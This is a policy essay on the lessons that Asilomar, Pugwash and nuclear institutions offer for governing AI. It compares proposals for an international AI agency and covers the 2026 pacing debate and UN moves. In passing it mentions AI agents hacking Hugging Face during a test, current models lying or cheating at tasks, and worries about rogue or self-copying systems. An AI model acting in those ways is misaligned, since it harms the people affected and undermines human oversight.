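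Public money mattered more after the pause than during it, because the NIH controlled grants, so nearly every academic biologist had to follow the guidelines. Private companies were free to ignore them, but Grace reports that they followed them more rigorously than most universities, since they had more money for safety and strong incentives to comply. This gives some hope that AI companies will accept safety standards, but less that they would accept a pause, because the guidelines let the biotechnology companies carry on with profitable work.

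Commercial interest in 1975 was greater than people usually remember. Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in 1974, and Berg was horrified when he found out a few weeks before the meeting. Cobb, a historian of genetic engineering, argues in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that the whole effort would have looked like a way of getting rich if the news had come out then. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and its shares doubled on their first day of trading in October 1980. The biologists had made their agreement shortly before keeping it could mean losing serious money.

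It is harder to say whether Asilomar made anyone safer, because the dangers that worried the scientists turned out to be close to non-existent, so the precautions had almost nothing to prevent. Grace asks what would have happened if the dangers had been real. If harmful organisms escaped about once a month and better procedures halved the chance of an outbreak, the procedures would halve the problem for organisms that cause stomach aches. But if a single escape would destroy civilisation, the same procedures would delay that by about a month. The weakened *E. coli* also proved hardier than its designers believed.

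We also don't know whether the biologists would have stopped for good if the evidence had supported doing so. Grace thinks they could have moved many experiments into stricter categories, but doubts they would easily have closed down a large part of their field, because many wanted to continue and a significant minority believed nobody should ever constrain science. They also tended to think their own experiments were safe while worrying about other people's. Even Pollack, who had raised the first alarm, has said he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake.

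Grace also compared Asilomar with efforts on AI risk in 2015. Both dealt with a fairly new danger that was complicated to assess, and neither could safely learn by trial and error. The clearest difference was timing. The biologists were worried about experiments they could do that week, while people working on AI risk expected the danger to be at least fifteen years away. Distinguished biologists also led the Asilomar effort themselves, whereas AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. Both differences have since narrowed a great deal. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned about swarms of rogue AI agents within six to twelve months.

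### Weapons, the public and a second Asilomar

The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference kept biological warfare and the genetic engineering of human beings off the agenda. But one working group warned about military uses of the research and recommended a ban by treaty, according to Grace. The Soviet Union had by then begun a secret weapons programme despite the new Biological Weapons Convention, and members of its friendly delegation there were involved.

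Berg and Baltimore told Grace that the meeting succeeded because they had restricted it to scientific questions, which experts could hope to settle. The critics object to this restriction. One of the lawyers, Alexander Capron, had told the scientists on the last evening that they weren't competent to weigh the risks of their experiments against the benefits, because that was a decision for society. Blue and Hogan (2024) develop this criticism in *Getting democracy wrong*, arguing that the Asilomar model lets the people who develop a technology, and may profit from it, define the problem before anyone else has a say, so that the public has to choose between deferring to the experts and reacting too late.

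In 2000, Capron organised a reunion at Asilomar, which many of the original organisers attended. The participants similarly agreed that the old model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had become polarised, and commercial interests had made it hard for the public to trust scientists as judges of their own work. The participants wanted future meetings to include a wider range of people and questions.

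Baltimore defended the 1975 meeting years later, saying that without Asilomar "things would have been a lot worse". Berg thought its openness had earned scientists a good deal of trust, and he valued the many journalists who attended because nobody could then call it a secret meeting. Watson, however, objected to the restraint itself and called the moratorium an emotional response that scientists should be ashamed of.

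Events in Cambridge support the critics on one point, because involving the public did not lead to the panic that Berg's fears might have suggested. The city council appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist, who visited laboratories and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. The city then wrote what were essentially the NIH guidelines into local law. *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes the lasting effect as a change in who was responsible, since a city now treated the research as a matter of public health. The outcome also reflected well on the scientists' guidelines, which had held up when people with no stake in them examined them.

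In February 2025, fifty years after the original conference, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for "The Spirit of Asilomar". The organisers tried to correct the first meeting's omissions. Cobb, who took part, reports that they invited social scientists, policymakers, activists, artists and members of indigenous groups, and that a fifth of the participants were young researchers. The programme covered biological weapons, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms into the environment, public involvement, and the use of AI in biotechnology.

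The meeting had too many people and subjects to agree on a single set of rules. Instead, participants drafted short statements called "entreaties", and the organisers published any that had the support of about thirty people, a tenth of those attending. The 1975 meeting, by contrast, was nearly unanimous. The organisers published 27 entreaties, and the one on AI in biotechnology was the most detailed. Cobb thinks this was a reasonable way to begin a conversation. The meeting also suggests a drawback to the critics' remedy, because a wider meeting will raise political disagreements that no containment level can settle.

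### What did Pugwash achieve?

Asilomar depended on scientists who controlled the experiments, whereas the scientists at Pugwash met to change the minds of the governments that controlled the weapons. Because the Pugwash meetings were private and unofficial, participants could try out ideas without committing anyone to them. Sundaram points out that the organisation was loose, with national groups that differed in character and in how they raised money. Soviet participants needed their government's approval to attend, which limited what they could say but also meant that someone in Moscow would probably read their reports.

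The movement's best-known claim concerns the treaty of August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had been stuck on underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviets suspected that inspectors would spy. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that could record tremors on each side's territory without foreign staff. In December Nikita Khrushchev offered John F. Kennedy three such stations in the Soviet Union and two or three inspections a year.

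An idea from a private meeting reached the head of a superpower within months, but it didn't produce the treaty. The two governments couldn't agree on the number of inspections and eventually left underground tests out of the treaty. They could detect the remaining kinds of test from outside each other's borders, so they no longer needed the black boxes. The Cuban Missile Crisis and public alarm about radioactive fallout had also given both leaders reasons to want an agreement.

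Pugwash has a somewhat better claim to credit for the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Soviet leaders at first thought such defences were obviously good because they protected people. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that a country facing a defended opponent would simply build more missiles. Soviet scientists heard this argument repeatedly over the following years, and their government eventually accepted limits. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits these contacts with influencing Soviet policy. He argues that few people had access to Soviet leaders, but a leader they persuaded could change policy quickly. Cost and fear of an American technological lead also pushed the Soviet Union towards limits, so the scientists' influence can't be measured.

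Pugwash participants could also carry messages. In 1967 Henry Kissinger used two Frenchmen with Pugwash connections, Herbert Marcovitch and Raymond Aubrac, who knew Ho Chi Minh personally, to pass an American offer to North Vietnam. The talks failed that autumn because a private channel couldn't make the governments willing to settle. Pugwash and Joseph Rotblat won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The evidence that Pugwash ended an arms race is weaker than the evidence that it gave officials workable ideas and a better understanding of the other side, which were useful when their governments wanted a deal.

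The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a deliberate attempt at something similar between China and the West. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first one in England in October 2023. When the group met in Beijing in March 2024, participants recalled how scientists and governments had worked together during the Cold War to help avert nuclear catastrophe. They proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and that no system should help people build weapons of mass destruction. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, they discussed how developers could show that their systems were safe and how countries could check such claims.

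These dialogues have produced more specific public statements than Pugwash usually did, and scientists from the two leading AI countries have signed the same text. It is too early to tell whether any of their ideas will become part of a government's negotiating position, as Pugwash's black box proposal did. In the 1960s, physicists had to persuade the White House or the Kremlin because governments owned the weapons. AI scientists also have to persuade companies, whose interests may differ from those of either government.

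### Promises not to race

The Future of Life Institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar produced 23 principles for AI. The organisers kept only those that at least 90% of the participants supported, and signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Under the fifth principle, on avoiding races, teams that develop AI should cooperate actively so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards. Blue and Hogan find many of the principles vague. This matters for the principle on races because nobody in 2017 specified what would count as cutting corners or who would decide. In 1975, by contrast, a biologist could look up which precautions an experiment needed.

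Signatories could therefore compete fiercely without clearly breaking the principle. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI, Google and others hurried to release more capable systems. The principle had the support of many leading figures, but it was too weak to prevent a race among their own companies. The principles may still have had some effect, since some of the companies also built up safety teams and tested their models before release.

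In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter quoted the Asilomar principles and listed human cloning and changes to the human germline among the technologies that society had already paused. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't stop by themselves.

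No major company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In April Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but he didn't present this as compliance with the letter. In May Google said it was training a new model, Gemini. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July, and it released its first chatbot in November.

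The 2023 letter copied the form of Berg's appeal, but the most important difference was who signed it. Berg and his fellow signatories were mostly deferring experiments they might otherwise have done themselves, and they could speak for much of their field. Most of the 2023 signatories had no power over the training runs they wanted to stop. The pause they asked for also had no natural end. Berg had promised a meeting to sort experiments by risk, but AI developers had no accepted way to decide when a more powerful model would be safe to train.

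The people who did control the training runs came much closer to Berg's position in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably, and Musk and Hassabis had signed the principle on races nine years earlier.

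Their agreement was much less definite than the 1974 moratorium. Nobody named the experiments that everyone would stop or a date for reviewing the decision. The firmest commitment was to openness. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). A great deal of money was also at stake by then. *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026), a radio report on whether AI leaders could follow the biologists, called the slowdown a collective action problem, because nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does.

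Some critics doubted the motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead gains from a rule that keeps every company in its current place. Karpf mainly asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Capron had asked the biologists the same question, which is harder to dismiss when those who appoint themselves regulators also own the product.

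### When an agreement may be illegal

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Their evidence is largely the essay and the public replies to it. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

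American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs accept that any of the companies may slow down alone, as OpenAI did in August when it delayed a model because of cybersecurity concerns, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down. To win, they will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and public statements by several chief executives that they like an idea may not amount to one.

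A good safety reason might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agreed to slow down. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The court said, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that a profession couldn't escape the law by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could try to distinguish their case, for example by agreeing on safety tests instead of on speed, but the less an agreement slowed development, the less it would resemble the biologists' moratorium.

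The biologists of 1974 faced no such obstacle, because they were mostly university scientists with public grants and weren't selling rival products. The law even pushed them towards agreement, as a lecture on liability helped break the deadlock at Asilomar. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman answered that companies needn't wait for an exemption before starting work. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. President Trump rejected the industry's calls for regulation.

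The AI companies also have no equivalent of the NIH, which could turn a voluntary rule into a condition of almost everyone's funding. Amodei seems to have drawn the same conclusion. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed principles for legislation alongside a list of steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the principles include compulsory testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, and a speed limit to stop AI systems from taking over the work of improving AI. A law of that kind would remove much of the antitrust problem at home, but it wouldn't bind a competitor in another country.

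## What would an "IAEA for AI" do, and who wants one?

A law in one country does little to constrain developers in another, so many people have called since 2023 for an IAEA for AI. Some of their designs have little in common beyond the name. OpenAI's would let companies build superintelligence under supervision, while MIRI's would stop anyone from building it.

### From the 1940s to the IAEA

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025), a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 studies that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Earlier studies often drew on the 1940s. Grace and Ord asked what physicists such as Szilard could do before the bomb existed, and other scholars examined the failed 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international control. More recent studies tend to draw on the IAEA, the NPT and later arms control treaties.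 Hatz suggests that AI's rapid development explains this "apparent shift", and adds that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

People study 1939 to learn whether scientists could have prevented the bomb. Those who study the IAEA assume that the technology exists and will spread, and want to know how governments can check what other governments do with it. Interest shifted gradually from the first question to the second. Hatz lists works from 2019 and 2021 that already discussed the IAEA as a model, and a 2025 study that returned to the 1946 plan.

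Most of the studies that discuss an IAEA for AI also stress its limits. Software is harder to track than uranium, companies rather than governments lead the work, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has made states agree about the danger. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. This is reasonable, but her sample probably favours the comparison because she left out works that made no recommendations about AI. A scholar who looked at nuclear history and found nothing to recommend wouldn't be among the 43.

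### Supervising the developers

The best-known proposal is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published on 22 May 2023. They wrote that any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would eventually have to answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test systems against safety standards, limit how widely they were deployed and set security requirements. Companies might start by adopting some of these measures voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. The agency would deal with existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

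The post also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit the yearly growth of AI capability, with the new agency backing the agreement. Altman's September 2026 support for a slower pace was therefore less of a reversal than it may have seemed.

OpenAI's post doesn't name a threshold or explain who would run the agency and what would happen to a country that refused to join. It also exempts everything the company was selling at the time. The three founders thought existing systems posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and they wanted companies and open-source projects to be able to build models below the threshold without licences or audits. There is a good practical reason for a high threshold, since an inspectorate that had to cover every chatbot would have little time for the dangerous ones. The proposal could also be read, more cynically, as a request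 for strict regulation of products that nobody had built yet.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the idea, and researchers began to work out what such an agency might do. In July 2023, eleven of them, including staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper lists eight jobs that might have to be done internationally, from safety research to controlling the supply of chips, and groups them into four possible institutions.

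The first, a Commission on Frontier AI, would establish where experts agree on AI's risks and benefits, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with vaccines. An AI Safety Project, whose precedent is CERN, would bring researchers together and supply them with compute and models.

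Only the governance organization resembles the IAEA. Ho and colleagues expect it to find monitoring across major geopolitical divides highly difficult, though they think the great powers might share an interest in safety. They also doubt that standards could keep up with the technology, and they don't know what would persuade states to take part. The IAEA partly solved the problem of participation by offering states help with nuclear technology as well as checking on them. Ho and colleagues give these two jobs to separate institutions, which makes each institution simpler but gives states less incentive to accept oversight, unless access to the Collaborative depends on obeying the governance organization.

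A month later Robert Trager, who had worked on that paper, and eleven others published *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They wanted an international organisation to certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. The organisation would assess a country's rules for AI and how well its regulator enforced them. Certified countries could refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

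Their precedents include the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how governments oversee aviation, and the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, contrasts this oversight of governments with an agency like the IAEA, which monitors individual projects and facilities, though he sees the two as ends of a spectrum.

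Certification appeals to governments because no foreign inspector needs to enter a data centre full of commercial secrets. But it depends heavily on the national regulator, and a government that badly wants its companies to win may be a poor judge of them. The penalty works best against small countries. Banks can easily avoid a small country on the task force's list, but a ban on every product that relies on American or Chinese AI would also hurt the countries imposing it.

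### Belfield's phased plan

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, thought the 2023 calls for an IAEA for AI had lacked a substantive proposal, so he set out to supply one. Like the IAEA, his International AI Agency would have a dual mandate, to spread the benefits of frontier AI and to set standards and monitor whether companies and countries kept to them. He thinks it could grow in five phases out of what governments were already doing.

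The first two phases would require little that was new. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries had set up to test models, would evaluate the next generation of models during 2025 and share data and methods through a network they had already agreed to form. In the third phase, governments would turn the best methods into common standards at the international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. Monitoring would begin in the fourth phase with checks on whether companies had published the safety policies they had promised and were following them. Inspectors would enter data centres only in the fifth phase, mainly to check that nobody had tampered with monitoring features built into the chips.

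Belfield defends this slow start with the history of the IAEA, whose first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and which took thirteen years to get a model agreement on inspections. But he also expects AI to move very quickly, and estimates that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. An agency that took as long as the IAEA to set up inspections might start them only after the developments it was supposed to supervise.

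The most valuable part of Belfield's plan is the penalty for breaking the rules. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. The NPT has a similar rule, which bars states from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to non-nuclear states for use without IAEA safeguards. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country couldn't stockpile enough to ignore the rules for long. The few countries that make the chips and the machines needed to produce them would have to cooperate, and most of those countries were already restricting sales to China.

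Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, because of mutual suspicion and Chinese anger at the existing restrictions. Such an agency could stop its members from undercutting one another on safety, but it would give them no assurance about Chinese developers. Countries outside the group might also see it as unfair, as many see the NPT, because it would let some countries have a powerful technology and deny it to others.

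Belfield answers three objections to the IAEA comparison. The first is that AI is intangible software, and he argues that training it takes huge, visible and expensive equipment. The second concerns the IAEA's record, which he thinks is much better than its critics allow. The third is that states don't agree on how dangerous AI is, and he expects independent tests of the models to supply the evidence. His plan assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. He accepts that better algorithms, or ways of spreading training over many sites, would make the plan much less attractive.

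### Prohibiting superintelligence

MIRI's researchers want to postpone superintelligence until somebody knows how to make it safe, potentially for decades, rather than supervise its development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody knows how to do that now, and that an international standards body wouldn't know either.

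The United States and China would lead the agreement and would be the first members of its Executive Council. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would look for existing chips using their intelligence agencies, sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

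These limits are very low. OpenAI wanted to leave ordinary models alone, and Belfield's plan starts from a common threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times higher. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took roughly four and five times the permitted compute. Scher and colleagues want a wide margin because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and because developers get better results from the same compute every year. To slow those gains, they would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms, with interviews and whistleblowers to help detect violations. This may be the hardest part of the agreement to accept, since it would bar some scientists from pursuing ideas they could work on with a laptop.

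The draft provides for sanctions, visa bans and chip export controls against countries that refuse to cooperate, and for disrupting a project if nothing else works. It covers the whole world because its drafters expect a partial ban to buy little time. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the others, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

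MIRI's researchers admit that their plan would mean giving up useful AI, cost industry and investors money, surrender the American lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also admit that the political will for it doesn't exist, and they offer it as an end goal with intermediate stages. OpenAI's founders argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and MIRI's researchers more or less agree where large collections of chips are concerned.

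The draft is a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A critical analysis of the book's argument, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), observes that the case for a treaty also requires showing that a treaty is the best way to avoid the catastrophe and that it has to come now, two claims the book defends much less fully. The MIRI report supports the first claim better than the book does, mainly by explaining why one country's pause wouldn't last. The second depends on how near superintelligence is, which is uncertain, though the report adds that chips will be harder to track the longer governments wait.

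Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, had drafted a treaty of this kind with Akash Wasil two years earlier. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) takes some of its principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its central provision is a worldwide ban on training AI with more than an agreed amount of compute. Miotti and Wasil noted that many people had called for international control of AI but few had written down what an agreement would contain.

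The choice between supervision and prohibition depends largely on whether an inspector could tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Belfield expects the institutes to learn how to do this as they gain experience with testing. MIRI's researchers point out that developers still can't reliably stop their current models from lying or cheating at tasks, which should be easier than controlling a superintelligence. A ban is also simpler to check in one respect, because inspectors only have to measure the size of a training run, not judge the resulting model. But if the danger turns out to be small, a ban would do far more harm than unnecessary inspections.

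| Proposal | What triggers oversight | What inspectors examine | Who decides | What follows a breach | Regulate or prohibit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability or compute above an unspecified threshold | AI systems, through audits and safety tests | An international authority | Limits on deployment; no penalty for states | Regulate |
| Ho and colleagues, governance organization | Advanced general-purpose AI | Possibly compliance with standards | States, perhaps with companies and civil society | Possibly refusal of a certificate or licence | Regulate |
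| Trager and colleagues | Civilian AI in any country | National rules and how regulators enforce them | An organisation that certifies countries | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | Regulate |
| Belfield | Training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | Company disclosures, later data centres and chips | An agency built on national safety institutes | Loss of advanced chip imports | Regulate |
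| Scher and colleagues | Training runs above 10²² FLOP, or more than 16 H100 chips | Chips, their use, and research | A council led by the United States and China | Sanctions, export controls, disruption | Prohibit above 10²⁴ FLOP |

### The European Commission as an inspectorate

The European Commission already has several of the powers that OpenAI described. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, if necessary with access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or take it off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties, which include testing for serious risks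 and reporting incidents, normally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

These rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. The Act works a little like Trager's import ban, because access to a rich market gives the EU influence over companies in California. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and it doesn't cover systems that states use only for military purposes. A developer that kept its most powerful model for internal use could argue that the Commission had no right to inspect it. The IAEA, by contrast, can inspect peaceful nuclear activity in non-nuclear states whether or not the material is for sale.

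Few other governments have rules that an international agency could take over. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compared the EU with nineteen other jurisdictions and found that only the EU and South Korea combine a definition of general-purpose AI with a numerical trigger. Most of the others rely on a written description of the technology. The rules cover much the same subjects almost everywhere, but countries differ on how to decide which models count.

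Belfield had expected thresholds of around 10²⁶ FLOP to provide the common starting point. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of Belfield's main examples, an American executive order.

### The United Nations in September 2026

The UN has so far built institutions for studying and discussing AI. According to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Guterres convened an advisory body in 2023, and in 2024 all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which commits them to cooperate more closely on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss how to respond. Neither body can carry out inspections. The panel resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues had imagined.

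According to a UN timeline, the panel said in June 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm. That summer, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI ran. On 21 September the panel published a brief on the incident and warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's (2026) *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, which he heads.

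On the same day, the leaders of Norway and Finland, with others, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They ask companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and ask governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

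This is the closest a group of governments has come to asking for an IAEA for AI, but it still falls some way short. The declaration leaves open whether the institution would have its own inspectors, and the only consequence it mentions when a model crosses a threshold is a meeting of states. No draft treaty came with it. The complete drafts come from campaigners and researchers such as Miotti and MIRI, who can't formally propose anything at the UN.

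The declaration has 22 signatures, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Aguirre counts 22 countries, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and another signature is from the Commission's president. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea are not on the published list, which remains open to others. Of the countries whose cooperation Belfield's chip agreement would need most, only the Netherlands signed.

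Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recruited some of the other leaders by text message. Mark Carney of Canada agreed within ten minutes, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, Wall Street Journal, 2026). Carney has his own proposal for a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board coordinates national financial regulators but can't compel them, so the body he has in mind may have much less power than the IAEA.

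In his farewell address to the General Assembly on 22 September, Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. Less than an hour later, Trump said that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026). He compared people who fear AI to those who had warned about climate change. Trump's rejection is a serious problem for every design in the table. Belfield's agency would depend on American control of the chip supply, and the MIRI council would have the United States as one of its two founding members.

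The companies were more willing than their government. On 23 September, Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, spoke to the Security Council. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). In Aguirre's summary, the three asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These requests were more modest than those Altman signed in 2023, which included inspections and limits on deployment, even though the models had since become far more capable.

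Aguirre welcomed the mood at the UN but wanted governments to act without waiting for a new institution. He asked every country to license AI developers, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt the most dangerous work and bar companies that don't comply from its market. This would avoid the need for nearly 200 states to agree. But a country with a small market has little leverage over a company unless others do the same.

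Some supporters have worked in international institutions. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, chaired The Elders, a group of former leaders, when it backed the IAEA idea in 2023. She and Ahmet Üzümcü, who ran the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague from 2010 to 2018, later signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The September 2025 appeal asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, and to enforce the agreement. A few weeks before that deadline, the Nordic declaration asks states only to explore creating an institution.

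Guterres leaves office at the end of the year, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical. One candidate wants AI regulated much as nuclear weapons are, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A Secretary-General can keep the subject on the agenda but can't overrule a permanent member of the Security Council. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an agency like the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

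### One agency or several?

Some scholars think it is a mistake to look for a single agency. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. Climate policy already works this way, with a scientific panel, several treaties, funds for poorer countries, and smaller groups of states and cities that go further than the rest.

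They give three reasons why this would suit AI. First, the work is too varied for one organisation, since explaining the science to governments has little to do with limiting military uses. Second, different tasks need different members. Every country might join a scientific panel, but only a few have the expertise or the shared interests to agree on security, and some bodies would need to admit companies. Third, governments could start with declarations and voluntary standards and make them stricter later, instead of waiting for a treaty that would take years to negotiate and might never come into force.

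Klein and Patrick also see a risk that, without anyone in charge, the institutions may duplicate some work and leave other work undone, and that it becomes harder to hold a government responsible. They add that countries that dislike one body can turn to another or found a rival. In July 2025, China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Klein and Patrick treat the governance of cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers has left it extremely fragmented.

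In March 2024 they wrote that the search for a single solution had faded. The September 2026 declaration suggests it has revived, although its signatories also want to build on existing mechanisms. Their forecast has held up better. The UN studies the science, the EU regulates its own market and national institutes test models, but nobody coordinates them.

This fragmentation matters most for inspections. If two inspectorates had different standards, a developer could choose the more lenient one, and a dangerous model trained under the weaker rules could harm people everywhere. Disagreement between two scientific panels would only be a nuisance. The argument for several bodies is therefore stronger for research, standards and sharing the benefits than for inspections, which are the reason the proposal is named after the IAEA.

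Nuclear governance is closer to a regime complex than the phrase "IAEA for AI" suggests, because the IAEA has never governed nuclear technology alone. The NPT supplies most of the obligations it checks, a separate group of exporting countries decides what its members may sell, and the United States and Russia verified cuts in their arsenals through bilateral treaties. An AI agency that copied only the IAEA's inspections would lack most of the arrangements those inspections relied on.

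## What would a "CERN for AI" do, and which version is meant?

People who call for a CERN for AI mostly want to build something rather than inspect what others build, but their plans differ widely. Some want shared computers for university researchers, some want a laboratory that studies how to make AI safe, and others want Europe to build models that can compete with American ones. The most ambitious version is a single global laboratory, with everyone else forbidden to develop the most advanced AI.

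### Why CERN worked

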